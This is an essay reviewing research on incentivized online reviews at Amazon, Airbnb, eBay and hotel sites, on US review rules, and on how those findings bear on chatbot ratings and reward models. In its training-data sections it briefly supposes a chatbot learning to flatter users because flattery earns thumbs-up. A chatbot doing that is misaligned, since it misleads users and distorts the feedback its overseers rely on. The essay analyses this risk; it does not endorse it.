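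Park, Shin and Xie suggest two psychological reasons why disclosure did not make reviewers stricter. Reviewers may have felt less guilty about a biased review after admitting the conflict of interest. They may also have exaggerated on purpose because they expected readers to discount what they wrote. The study did not test either idea. The University of Florida describes conversations in which some reviewers who consistently gave free products five stars believed they were being honest.

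### Sales and complaints after the deletions

Amazon deleted incentivized reviews over time, so by March 2017 some products had lost some or all of theirs, while others had lost none. This natural experiment let Park, Shin and Xie compare how the two groups' sales changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the team used sales rank, where 1 is the best seller and a higher number is worse. An example with invented numbers shows how the method works:

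| | Average rank before the ban | Average rank after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products that lost reviews | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1.20 |
| Products that kept them | 8,000 | 8,800 | 1.10 |

Both groups slipped down the rankings, perhaps because newer products overtook them. If the first group would have slipped by the same 10 percent as the second without the deletions, then the deletions worsened its rank by $1.20/1.10 - 1$, or 9.1 percent. The groups can start at different ranks, as long as their ranks were changing by the same percentage.

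The team estimated this effect with daily data from April 2016 to March 2017:

$$\ln(S_{it}) = \lambda\,(\text{Treat}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta X_{it} + \gamma_i + M_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $S_{it}$ is the sales rank of product $i$ on day $t$. $\text{Treat}_i$ is 1 for products that lost incentivized reviews, $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after the ban, $\gamma_i$ is a baseline for each product, and $M_t$ captures changes common to all products in a given month. The controls include price and the number and average rating of the remaining reviews. The estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.087, which also corresponds to a 9.1 percent change in rank because $e^{0.087} - 1 = 0.091$. The fall in units sold may have been larger or smaller.

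The deletions therefore reduced the products' sales, so disclosed incentivized reviews had been attracting buyers. Products with more incentivized reviews were more likely to lose some, but the two groups' sales had moved in parallel before the ban, so comparing them is reasonable. The effect was larger for products whose average rating fell more when the reviews disappeared. These products may also have lost more reviews, so part of the effect could come from shoppers' preference for products with many reviews.

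The lost sales would have hurt buyers as well as sellers if those buyers would have liked the products. To check, the team counted one-star verified reviews and found 4.3 percent fewer after the deletions than the comparison group would predict. Lower sales alone should reduce complaints, but the drop was still about 3 percent after the team adjusted for sales rank. This suggests that some of the lost buyers would have been disappointed.

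Amazon banned incentivized reviews in Britain seven weeks after it banned them in the United States, which allowed a second test. The team used the gap to compare the same products on the American and British sites. Sales rank on the American site worsened by about 26 percent relative to Britain, and one-star reviews fell by about 7 percent. The sales estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 51 percent, but it points in the same direction and doesn't depend on which reviews Amazon deleted first.

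### Amazon Vine and the question of who commissions a review

Vine reviewers also get free products. A seller supplies the items, Amazon lists them, and each reviewer picks one or two a month. Sellers don't choose the reviewers or learn who they are. Amazon invites people whose earlier reviews it considers trustworthy and helpful. It doesn't require them to write anything, and it marks the reviews they do write with a badge.

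Free products don't always inflate ratings. Park, Shin and Xie applied the same regression to 432 products with both Vine and verified reviews, and found that Vine ratings were 0.035 stars lower, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.03, so the data are hard to reconcile with inflation near 0.48 stars. The gap also didn't depend on product quality.

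The team argues that rating inflation depends on who commissions the review. A seller wants high ratings for its own product, and a reviewer who depends on sellers for more free products has a reason to give them. Amazon earns money from many competing products, so it gains little if one of them looks better than it is. Vine reviewers can therefore criticize a product and still expect to receive more free ones.

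The way sellers select reviewers could explain much of the same evidence, even if no reviewer tried to please a seller. Suppose 50 generous reviewers honestly give five stars to 80 percent of products and average 4.8 stars, while 50 strict ones give five stars to 30 percent and average 3.9. Sellers first hire all 100, and the average rating is 4.35. They then rehire only the people whose last rating was five stars. After two rounds of rehiring, the average rises to about 4.7, although nobody rates products differently than before. This would fit the reviewers who gave free products five stars and believed they were honest.

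Selection can't explain the 0.17-star gap within the same reviewer, but a sense of obligation might. *Effects of a Platform Initiated Reviewer Incentive Program* cites earlier research in which people who received free products from independent sellers repaid the favour with higher ratings. A Vine reviewer has no contact with the seller and may feel less obliged.

Vine differs from the old trade in who picks the reviewers, who hands out future rewards, and whether the reviewer and the seller know each other. We can't tell from the study which of these differences removed the inflation. Vine reviewers may also be stricter than ordinary buyers in ways that the controls for rank and experience don't capture, which could hide a small effect of the free product. A better test would randomly assign the same reviewers to seller-run and platform-run programs. For now, the evidence for having the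 platform run the whole program instead of sellers is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why that works.

The same problem could arise with the people AI companies pay to test and rate their chatbots. If a company rehired only the testers who liked its answers, its ratings would improve for the same reason as in the example, even if every tester was truthful.

### Organic reviews after the ban

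Incentivized reviews might also have affected organic reviewers, who wrote without an incentive. In *Platform Intervention and Ecosystem Response*, Park, Wu and colleagues used 15.3 million Amazon reviews to compare products that had received incentivized reviews with similar products that had not. After the ban, the affected products received 5 percent more organic reviews a week. Their organic reviews were also 9 percent longer, included more images and received more helpful votes, but the ratings and tone did not change.

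The team considered two ways that incentivized reviews could influence organic ones. In the first, a customer sees a page full of detailed reviews and doesn't write one because there seems to be nothing to add. Deleting the incentivized reviews would then lead to more organic ones. In the second, customers read the disclosures as a sign that the seller is trying to manipulate them and become more sceptical of the reviews. The increase in organic reviews fits the first mechanism, which the team calls information crowd-out, and an online experiment also supported their account. Crowding out was weaker and scepticism stronger where readers gave the reviews more attention.

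An earlier version of the research reached partly different conclusions. Park, Aziz and Lee used another statistical method to compare 2,750 products that got at least a tenth of their reviews from incentivized reviewers with 18,879 that got none. They also found more organic reviews after the ban, though the increase faded with time. But these reviews became shorter, more negative and less likely to include images. The newer study's results are more credible because it has a larger sample and individually matched comparison products. Still, only the increase in the number and helpfulness of reviews appears in both versions, and the direction of the other effects depends on the method.

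Unchanged organic ratings are compatible with the fall in one-star reviews that Park, Shin and Xie found. One-star reviews made up 11 percent of verified reviews in their data, so 4.3 percent fewer of them would raise the average rating by less than 0.02 stars, even if the drop reflected a real reduction in disappointed customers.

Crowding out of this kind is unlikely to affect thumbs data because chatbot users, unlike Amazon's customers, can't see how much feedback others have already given. Paying some users to rate answers might still affect people's willingness to rate in other ways.

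### Five-star reviews in private groups

The ban ended the open trade, but sellers could still pay for reviews secretly. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The researchers found about 23 active groups on an average day between March and October 2020. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, although many sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

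A reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted five stars and then received a refund through PayPal. Sellers of about 15 percent of the products added a commission, which averaged \$6.24. To avoid detection, sellers told reviewers which words to type into Amazon's search box instead of sending them a link to the product. They typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting, and wanted long reviews with photos. Because the reviewer had placed an order, Amazon tagged the review as a verified purchase.

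This was worse for shoppers than the trade Amazon had banned. The earlier reviewers disclosed the free product and, at least officially, could write what they liked. In the Facebook groups, reviewers got refunds only for five-star reviews, nobody disclosed the arrangement, and some reviewers never opened the box.

Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers bought such reviews. Weekly reviews roughly doubled and sales rose. Average ratings returned to their earlier level within two to four weeks. When a seller stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, which suggests that buyers had been misled. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already benefited.

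The ban left a large hidden market in place, and some sellers probably moved into it, but the evidence doesn't establish that the ban created it. The timing fits, and sellers who could no longer openly offer free products for reviews had a clear motive to do so secretly. But He and colleagues began collecting data three years after the ban, so they have no earlier figures to compare with, and Amazon was already suing people over review manipulation before October 2016. Park, Wu and colleagues looked at sellers' strategies after the ban and concluded that a shift to undisclosed incentivized reviews did not drive their results, though some sellers may still have shifted.

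The hidden market was still operating in October 2026, when Osborne's *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, described sellers and business owners using Facebook and specialised websites to buy five-star reviews for Amazon and Google Maps. *Misinformation and Mistrust* used a model of how shoppers choose products to estimate the harm on Amazon. It concluded that fake reviews leave consumers worse off, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and ultimately hurt Amazon too. Most of the harm to shoppers comes from bad purchases by people who believe the reviews, and a smaller share comes from mistakes caused by distrust of reviews.

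### US rules on reviews up to 2026

American law treats incentives less strictly than Amazon does. In August 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, published its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (FTC, 2024), which took effect that October. The rule prohibits fake reviews and the use of incentives to obtain reviews that express "a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative". It also covers undisclosed reviews by company insiders and some ways of suppressing bad reviews. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives a maximum civil penalty of \$53,088 per violation.

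A seller may still give away products in exchange for honest reviews. Under the FTC's rule, a business can offer \$5 to anyone who posts a review, but not to people who "tell us how much you loved your visit", because that wording implies that the review must be positive. The rule doesn't require reviewers to disclose every incentive. JD Supra's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Incentivized Reviews* explains that the FTC left disclosure to its Endorsement Guides, which cover connections between a reviewer and a business that readers wouldn't expect. Exchanging free products for reviews, which Amazon banned in 2016, would therefore remain legal on another site if reviewers disclosed the free product and sellers did not ask for praise.

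The FTC's rule largely leaves businesses free to choose who reviews their products. According to FTC staff guidance, a business does not violate the rule simply by expecting a review to be positive. The rule also does not specifically prohibit asking only customers who seem happy, although both practices might violate the broader law against deceptive conduct. Amazon sellers before 2016 could have produced much of the inflation that Park, Shin and Xie measured without asking for five stars.

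According to the same guidance, a business whose employees disclose where they work in their reviews may still mislead customers if those reviews materially raise the average rating, because some shoppers look only at the stars. Those shoppers don't see the disclosure, which appears only in the review text.

Enforcement has increased. The FTC sent warning letters in December 2025, which DLA Piper (2025) took as a sign that it would pursue violations of the rule on their own, not only when they came up in other investigations. In the same period, the FTC cancelled an earlier settlement with Rytr, which had offered an AI tool for writing customer reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026), the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service for civil penalties on May 11, 2026, accusing it of posing as a local repair business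 and violating the rule.

In November 2026, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay \$100 million to settle FTC allegations about its reviews, delivery times and suppliers (D'Innocenzio, *Shein to pay \$100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, 2026). The order bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account.

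The rule on reviews probably doesn't apply to thumbs data, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation that appears on a website or platform for displaying such evaluations, and a thumbs-up goes privately to the company. An AI company that gave users free credits for clicking thumbs-up would be buying positive ratings, but the rule apparently wouldn't cover it. The rule exists to protect shoppers who read reviews. Shoppers don't read thumbs data, but the data can still affect millions of people if the company trains on them.

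### What this means for training data

Labelling a biased rating does not correct it. Most incentivized reviews in Park, Shin and Xie's sample were glowing despite the label, and they still raised sales. A label such as "this rating came from a paid tester" has no effect on a reward model if engineers pool all the ratings and train the model only on the conversation, the answer and the score. A star average leaves out disclosures in the same way.

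A reward model could, in principle, use labels better than shoppers do. Engineers could estimate how much each source inflates its ratings and subtract that amount. But in the Amazon figures, subtracting 0.30 stars, the inflation for a product of middling quality, from every incentivized rating would leave the worst product 0.18 stars too high and the best 0.18 too low. The correction would fix the overall level but leave the difference between good and bad products too small, which is the error that matters for training.

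Engineers would also have to measure the inflation first. Park, Shin and Xie could measure it because the average product in their sample had dozens of reviews of each kind, and they had independent quality scores for some other products. But usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer, so to reproduce the study, a company would have to show the same answers to paid testers, ordinary users and expert judges, and compare their judgments.

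Deleting biased ratings can work better than disclosing them. After Amazon deleted the incentivized reviews, shoppers made fewer disappointing purchases without having to learn to read disclosures. But deletion worked so well partly because the reviewers had identified themselves. The later, secret reviews were harder to find, and half of them might have misled shoppers before Amazon acted. Timing matters even more in training, because removing a rating from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, whereas a deleted review stops influencing new shoppers. If a company retrained its chatbot every month and took 100 days to find bad ratings, those ratings would already have influenced about three versions.

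A ban can also destroy useful information. When Amazon allowed reviews of free products as long as reviewers disclosed the exchange, reviewers had a reason to disclose it, and researchers could find incentivized reviews by searching for a few phrases. After the ban, disclosure would only get the review deleted. Similarly, if a company dismissed every paid annotator who admitted to rushing through a batch of ratings, annotators could soon stop admitting it, and the company would keep training on rushed ratings. If it instead asked annotators to flag rushed ratings without penalty, it would find more of them and could leave them out of the training data.

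Biased ratings can also influence a product by hidden routes inside a company. Suppose a company stops training its chatbot on thumbs data because the ratings favour flattering answers. It might still choose between two versions with an A/B test, which gives each version to randomly chosen users and compares the results. If it releases whichever version gets more thumbs-up, users' taste for flattery still shapes the chatbot. The bias would be harder to trace because the training data would contain no biased ratings.

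### Is an AI company more like a seller or a marketplace?

If rating inflation depends on who commissions the rating, it matters whether an AI company is more like an Amazon seller or Amazon itself.

There is a good case that an AI company is more like Amazon than like a seller. Sellers use reviews to persuade other customers, but an AI company mostly collects thumbs data to find out which answers were good. If the ratings are inflated, the company misleads itself and wastes money training a worse product. It doesn't normally reward a thumbs-up, and users have no reason to fear losing access if they click thumbs-down. This arrangement is closer to Vine, where reviewers can dislike a product and still expect another, than to the old trade with sellers.

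One reason to compare an AI company to the seller rather than to Amazon is that it makes the product its users are rating. Amazon could be fairly neutral between two blenders because it sold both, but an AI company's users see no competitor's answers on the page. The company also decides which users to ask, when to ask them and how to interpret the results. High ratings can help it attract customers and investors. They can also help an internal team show that its latest update worked, so that team may not look very hard for reasons to distrust them.

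Even a marketplace isn't completely neutral about reviews. He and colleagues point out that Amazon might profit from fake positive reviews in the short run, since they increase sales. Its interest in accurate ratings depends on how much it values customers' future trust. An AI company faces a similar choice when an answer pleases a user today but causes trouble a month later.

Even if an AI company collects ratings impartially, as a marketplace would, training on them can inflate them, as sellers did. Before 2016, inflation required a seller who picked friendly reviewers and a reviewer who wanted more free products. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, whether they are accurate or just pleasant to read. Vine kept the maker of a product away from its reviewers, but a chatbot interacts directly with the people who rate it. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, training can teach the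 chatbot to compliment them, even though nobody at the company offered them anything.

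## Rewards that do not require praise

The free products that Amazon sellers gave reviewers before 2016 were a reason both to write a review and to please the seller. A company can reward reviews without asking for praise, and whether that biases the ratings depends partly on what the reviewer must do to earn the reward.

A flat payment goes to anyone who posts a review, regardless of its content. A payment for praise, such as the refunds in the Facebook groups, goes only to people who post a high rating. A renewable reward does not formally depend on the rating, but the payer chooses who gets the next one, as Amazon sellers did.

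A simple model helps to predict the effect of a flat payment. Let $m$ be how strongly a customer wants to share an opinion, $c$ the effort of writing it down, and $r$ the payment. The customer posts a review if

$$m + r \ge c$$

If writing a review takes 5 units of effort, a furious or delighted customer with $m = 8$ will post without payment, but a lukewarm one with $m = 2$ will not. A flat payment of 3 brings in the lukewarm customer, while a payment of 1 goes only to people who would have posted anyway.

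| Reward | People it attracts | Expected effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | Customers with lukewarm opinions | Closer to the typical customer's opinion, so usually lower |
| Payment for praise | Anyone willing to post five stars | Almost all high, whatever the quality |
| Renewable reward | Reviewers the payer likes | Inflated, if the payer wants high ratings |

A flat payment could still bias reviews. Reviewers may feel grateful to whoever paid them, put in only as much effort as the payment requires, or be in a good mood because of the reward. The American Marketing Association's *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews* (2022) describes research in which people's pleasure at being paid carried over into what they wrote.

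### Airbnb's \$25 coupon

The largest test of a flat payment took place on Airbnb, the home-rental site, between April 2014 and May 2016. Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analysed the results in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*. Both worked for Airbnb during part of the research.

The experiment covered homes that had received a booking but had no reviews. If a guest had not posted a review within about eight or nine days of leaving, Airbnb emailed them a reminder. For 326,602 randomly chosen homes, the email contained only the reminder. For another 328,266, it also offered a \$25 coupon for posting a review, good or bad. The coupon was valid for a year on stays costing at least \$75.

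| | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who posted a review | 24.19% | 37.05% |
| Average rating | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| Five-star reviews | 62.9% | 58.0% |
| Four-star reviews | 27.7% | 30.6% |
| Three-star reviews | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| One- and two-star reviews | 3.6% | 3.7% |

The coupon raised the review rate by 53 percent and lowered the average rating, as the model predicts. If the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have posted anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars, and just under half had five stars. The guests who responded to the coupon had not rated earlier trips more harshly than others had. They had taken cheaper and shorter trips, and may have responded because \$25 matters more to people on a budget.

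The coupon reduced selection bias but did not remove it. Nearly two thirds of the guests offered it still posted no review. Guests who had complained to Airbnb about their stay were less likely than others to post one, so the worst experiences remained underrepresented.

Fradkin and Holtz then checked whether the extra reviews had helped hosts or later guests. Over the next 120 days, homes in the coupon group received 0.0416 more bookings each, on average. Only some of these homes got a review because of the coupon, so the effect of one extra review is larger:

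$$\frac{0.0416}{0.1286} \approx 0.32 \text{ bookings}$$

Dividing the coupons' effect on bookings by the 12.86-point increase in the review rate gives an increase of about 9 percent in bookings per extra review. But the bookings were shorter, and the researchers found no significant change in total nights or revenue. They estimate that the coupons cost Airbnb roughly \$250,000.

Later guests did not benefit either. About 1 percent of stays led to a complaint in both groups. Guests who stayed at homes in the coupon group booked 1.6 percent fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, or about 1 percent fewer after adjusting for differences between guests and trips. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign that the coupons led to worse matches between guests and homes. The effect is small, and nights booked is an indirect measure of satisfaction, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence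 that the program had no large benefit.

### Why less biased reviews did not help

Most of the homes would soon have had a review anyway. By August 2016, 78.4 percent of the coupon group had at least one, compared with 72.8 percent of the other group. The median home in the coupon group got its first review only six days sooner.

Airbnb's way of displaying ratings also hid much of the difference. Airbnb showed no stars until a home had three ratings, then rounded the average to the nearest half star. A home with four five-star ratings and one four-star rating averages 4.8, which Airbnb displayed as 5. A home can also take only one booking per night, so more interest from travellers didn't always lead to more nights booked. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021), an earlier version of the research, also found that hosts did not add photos or rewrite their descriptions in response.

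The most important finding for AI training is that a five-star rating was a weaker sign of quality when guests had been offered the coupon. After a five-star review, the next guest's rating was about 0.02 stars lower in the coupon group than in the other group. After a four-star review, the gap was about 0.03 stars. These differences are tiny, and Fradkin and Holtz warn that homes with a given first rating may have differed between the groups in other ways. Still, the pattern shows how average ratings can fall while individual ratings become more inflated. The coupon drew reviews from guests with middling stays who would not otherwise have posted one, and some of them apparently rounded up to five stars.

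The same could happen with thumbs data, which offers only two choices. In an example with invented numbers, unpaid users leave 100 thumbs-up, 90 of them on excellent answers, and 10 thumbs-down. A small reward brings in 100 more ratings from people who had no strong opinion. They leave 60 thumbs-up, only 30 of them on excellent answers, and 40 thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up that mark an excellent answer falls from 90 to 75 percent, even though the drop in the approval rate from 91 to 76 percent looks like a correction for excessive praise. A reward model trained on these ratings would have more examples of bad answers, but a thumbs-up would be a less reliable sign of an excellent one.

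Some explanations for the Airbnb result don't apply to chatbots. If one guest doesn't review a home, later guests still can, but a chatbot answer usually has only one reader. Airbnb's rounding also has no equivalent if engineers train on the individual ratings. More ratings might therefore help an AI company more than they helped Airbnb, if the paid ratings are accurate.

### Rebates from an eBay seller

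Airbnb paid guests to rate other people's homes, while Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested what happens when sellers pay for feedback on their own sales. They opened two eBay accounts and auctioned identical USB drives, which sold for about \$3.80 on average. Some listings offered a rebate of \$1 or \$2 for "honest feedback" and made clear that any feedback would qualify. The researchers shipped some drives immediately and deliberately delayed others by two weeks.

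When shipping was fast, 76 percent of buyers left feedback without a rebate, 79 percent with \$1 and 93 percent with \$2. All of it was positive, so the rebate had no room to improve it. Slow shipping gave buyers something to complain about:

| Slow shipping | No rebate | \$1 rebate | \$2 rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Left feedback | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Positive | 7 | 9 | 10 |
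| Neutral or negative | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Here a flat payment made buyers more forgiving of bad service, when it should have made their feedback more representative. The numbers are very small, and the difference between no rebate and a \$2 rebate is four neutral or negative ratings. The version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* published in *Management Science* also concludes that rebates barely increased the amount of feedback but significantly reduced negative feedback after slow shipping.

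Cabral and Li think buyers were returning a favour. A mistake in the experiment offers a little support for this. In the first phase, a research assistant paid the \$1 rebates before buyers had left feedback, so they could keep the money without leaving any. Of the 60 buyers in that phase, 48 left feedback, the same number as in the next phase, when payment depended on it. Gratitude could explain this, but so could buyers not noticing the offer. Each group of 60 also included buyers who were not offered a rebate.

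Soon after the experiment, the Chinese marketplace Taobao introduced rebates that gave the seller less influence. The seller deposited the money, and Taobao's software decided which reviews were informative enough to earn it, regardless of whether they were positive. In *When Paying Off for Reviews Pays Off*, Yu, Khern-am-nuai and Pinsonneault call this kind of reward performance-contingent because it depends on the quality of the review. It gives reviewers a reason to make an effort, though they may still feel grateful to the seller if they know the seller is paying.

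### Choosing what to review, and how much to write

In *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues used Amazon as a comparison to study a review site that suddenly began paying for reviews. Reviews became significantly more positive and lower in quality. The site attracted more new reviewers, but existing ones took part less. According to *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms*, by Burtch, Hong and colleagues (2018), an early version of this research studied the electronics retailer Best Buy, which offered points worth \$0.50 per review. The number of reviews rose and their average length fell.

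This was a flat payment from a retailer with many competing products, yet ratings went up. One likely reason is that reviewers could choose what to review. After the payments began, they disproportionately chose products that already had high ratings. Airbnb's guests, by contrast, could earn a coupon only by reviewing the stay they had just finished. If a chatbot company paid users for ratings and let them choose which answers to rate, they might choose short, familiar answers that took little effort to judge.

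The drop in participation by existing reviewers fits a long-standing finding in psychology that payment can weaken people's own motivation for a task. This effect may vary from person to person. *Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution*, a study of a Chinese review community, found that the effect of money depended on how socially connected the reviewer was.

Burtch and colleagues tested payment directly with 2,000 customers of an online children's clothing shop in China, split at random into five groups. One group heard nothing and wrote 16 reviews. The others received a text message asking for a review:

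| Message | Reviews | Length compared with a plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27 | |
| ¥10 coupon (about \$1.50) | 73 | No significant difference |
| "3,786 other buyers" reviewed last month | 41 | About 48% longer |
| Both | 70 | About 47% longer |

The coupon nearly tripled the number of reviews, and a ¥5 coupon had much the same effect. Mentioning other buyers did more to lengthen reviews than the coupons did. In a second experiment, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, offering four cents raised the share who gave feedback on a survey from 33 to 48 percent. Payment had no visible effect on how positive the comments were in either experiment, but the samples may have been too small to detect one.

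The team therefore turned to 90,764 Amazon reviews, some by people who had received a discount from the retailer for agreeing to write one. The discounted reviews were 6 percent shorter than unpaid reviews and their ratings were 0.031 stars higher, after adjustment for product, reviewer and date. That is less than a fifth of the 0.17-star gap that Park, Shin and Xie found within top-ranked Amazon reviewers. Top-ranked reviewers may have had more to gain from staying on good terms with sellers, though the studies also differed in their products and methods.

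Ratings of employers also provide evidence that payment can reduce bias. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu and colleagues used data from Glassdoor, where people review the companies they work for. Those data don't include the opinions of employees who didn't post reviews, so the team also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Some participants had to review their employer, while others could choose whether to. The voluntary reviews had a different distribution from the compulsory ones, but the gap shrank when the team offered relatively high pay or appealed to people's wish to help others. The need for high pay fits the rule $m + r \ge c$, under which a small reward may not attract any new reviewers.

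These results suggest that a flat payment works best when the payer doesn't make the product, the reviewer can't choose what to review, and the amount is large enough to bring in people with mild opinions. No experiment has varied all three conditions, so this is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways.

### How free samples changed reviewers' other ratings

A reward can also influence a reviewer's unrewarded ratings. Pu, Kwark and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-reduction or reciprocity?*, studied how reviewers who joined Amazon Vine between 2007 and 2009 rated products they had bought with their own money. After they joined, their average rating for these products rose by 0.093 stars, or 2.25 percent, compared with similar reviewers who had not joined.

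Ratings rose only in categories where the reviewers had received free samples, whereas gratitude towards Amazon should have raised them for all kinds of products. The rise was larger where products were similar to one another, and it grew with the number of samples from that category. Pu and colleagues conclude that the samples taught reviewers to choose better. Someone who has tried three free pairs of headphones has a better idea of which pair to buy next. However, reviewers weren't randomly assigned to Vine, and those who requested many samples in a category may already have been learning about it in other ways.

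If this explanation is right, the higher ratings were truthful but would still mislead beginners, who are less skilled at choosing. People who rate chatbots regularly may similarly learn which questions a chatbot handles well and how to word them, so their ratings could rise while the model stays the same. A company comparing ratings from month to month would then mistake the raters' growing skill for a better product.

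### Paying people to rate AI answers

Paid annotators usually receive a flat payment, by the hour or by the task. They have less opportunity than an eBay buyer to return a favour, because they typically compare two answers from the same company's models, and gratitude to the company gives them no reason to pick one over the other. Low effort is a greater danger. Suppose careful annotators prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, padded one 70 percent of the time, while careless annotators always pick the longer one. If 30 percent of the annotators are careless, the accurate answer wins only 49 percent of the comparisons ($0.7 \times 0.7$), and the reward model learns to score padded answers higher.

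Payment becomes a renewable reward if the company gives more work to annotators whose choices match its guidelines or their colleagues' choices. Annotators then have a reason to guess what the checker wants and suppress their own judgement. This would push ratings towards conformity, which may or may not mean praise. The review studies don't estimate the size of this effect, and no published experiment appears to have measured it by varying how annotators are paid.

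WildChat gave users free chatbot access in exchange for sharing their conversations. This resembles a flat payment, except that nobody had to rate anything. Users had no reason to flatter the model, since their access didn't depend on what they wrote about it. Selection bias is the more likely problem, because people willing to give up their privacy for free access may ask different things than paying subscribers do.

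WildChat users showed no obvious sign of gratitude in what they wrote. Peng and colleagues found far more complaints than praise. But the collection has no comparison group of users who paid for the same model, so we can't rule out that free access made people somewhat more forgiving. It also doesn't show how the same users would have responded if asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A company could also pay its users a flat credit for each rating. None of the largest AI companies appears to do this for ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and there seems to be no published evidence on how credits would change those ratings. The marketplace studies suggest that credits might bring in users with mild opinions, as Airbnb's coupon did, but might also make users more forgiving of a company that had just paid them, as eBay's rebates seemed to.

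An AI company could test how rewards affect ratings by offering credits to randomly chosen users for rating randomly chosen answers. It would need to look beyond the average rating. With incentives on Airbnb, the average fell, but five-star reviews also became less informative. Comparing the ratings with expert judgments of the same answers would show whether a paid thumbs-up was as good a sign of quality as an unpaid one. Paying only for informative ratings, as Taobao did for reviews, would be harder. Taobao's software could check whether a review mentioned the product's main features, but a single click can only be checked for agreement with someone else's.

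## Asking for a rating without paying for it

Companies can also ask for reviews without offering anything in return. In Airbnb's comparison group, 24 percent of guests posted a review after getting only a reminder email. A request reminds people who would have forgotten and makes reviewing easier, so it changes which customers respond. If the people who respond to requests are mostly satisfied, the same 90 percent approval rate could be a good result before a company starts asking and a poor one afterwards.

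### Who responds to a request

In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) studied 189,842 hotel bookings from the summer of 2017 on a large European travel site. For the experiment, the site randomly assigned customers to get their first reminder to write a review one, two, five or nine days after the trip. Customers rated hotels from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme. On the first day after the trip, 55 percent of reviews from customers due a reminder that day were extreme, compared with 61 percent from customers due one later. The shares of very good and very bad reviews both fell, so the average rating hardly changed in most comparisons.

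Brandes and his co-authors think that people with middling experiences are more likely to forget to write a review, and that the reminder prompts some of them to do it. The usual explanation is that such people never cared enough to write, but in the team's model, a reminder would then increase the share of extreme reviews. The email also linked directly to the review form, so it may have helped by saving effort.

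The travel site had opinions only from customers who posted. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, also had private ratings from guests who did not. A hotel group emailed guests a satisfaction survey with ratings out of ten, then asked a random quarter of those who completed it to post a review on its website. Among the 293,143 guests it didn't ask, the 5 percent who had rated their stay 4 or lower wrote 10 percent of the reviews. Requests made guests at every level of satisfaction more likely to post, with the largest proportional increase among those who had given a 7 or 8.

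Karaman measured how well the reviewers represented all the guests with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_s \alpha_s \log \frac{\alpha_s}{\hat\alpha_s}$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is the share of all surveyed guests who privately gave rating $s$, and $\hat\alpha_s$ is the share of reviewers who did. The divergence is zero when the two groups' shares match exactly. It was 0.078 for guests who posted unasked and 0.016 for those who posted after a request.

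However, requests did not make the average rating more accurate. Guests at a typical hotel privately rated their stay 4.41 on a five-point scale. In Karaman's simulations, the public average would be 4.51 if the group asked everyone and 4.49 if it asked no one. Very satisfied guests were common and were overrepresented to a similar degree either way. Only about 2 percent of guests answered the survey, so even the private ratings came from a small, self-selected sample.

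In other data, ratings that followed a request were clearly higher. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, analysed 238,809 reviews from four large online retailers and found that customers who responded to an email gave up to half a star more than those who came to the website on their own, with averages of 4.3 and 3.88. The gap doesn't measure how the email changes any one customer's rating, because unhappy buyers may be the ones who go to the website unprompted.

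Ratings on the website fell by about 0.0125 stars with each additional review of a product, or a quarter of a star after 20 reviews, while the emailed ratings stayed level. Stable ratings are better only if the product has stayed the same too, even though they look more trustworthy.

### Reviews that requests displace

Askalidis and Malthouse found that after a retailer began emailing requests for reviews, its website still received as many unprompted reviews as before, with similar ratings.

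Requesting reviews had different effects on TripAdvisor. Gao and co-authors (2025), whose results Chen and colleagues summarise, studied hotels that joined the site's program for requesting reviews. The number of reviews rose by 34.3 percent and ratings rose by 0.151 stars, but reviews became 16.9 percent shorter and less specific. Organic reviews fell by 15.5 percent, presumably in part because some guests who answered a request would have posted anyway. Hotels chose whether to join, and Karaman cites press reports that some asked only guests they expected to be positive.

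A request can also move complaints elsewhere. Karaman's hotel group first tested its requests for a week at a few hundred randomly chosen hotels. Over the next four months, one-star TripAdvisor reviews of the American hotels in the test fell by 48 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. Disappointed guests had apparently complained on the hotel's own site and felt no need to do so again. A chatbot company that adds a rating prompt might receive fewer complaints through customer support, even if the chatbot hasn't improved.

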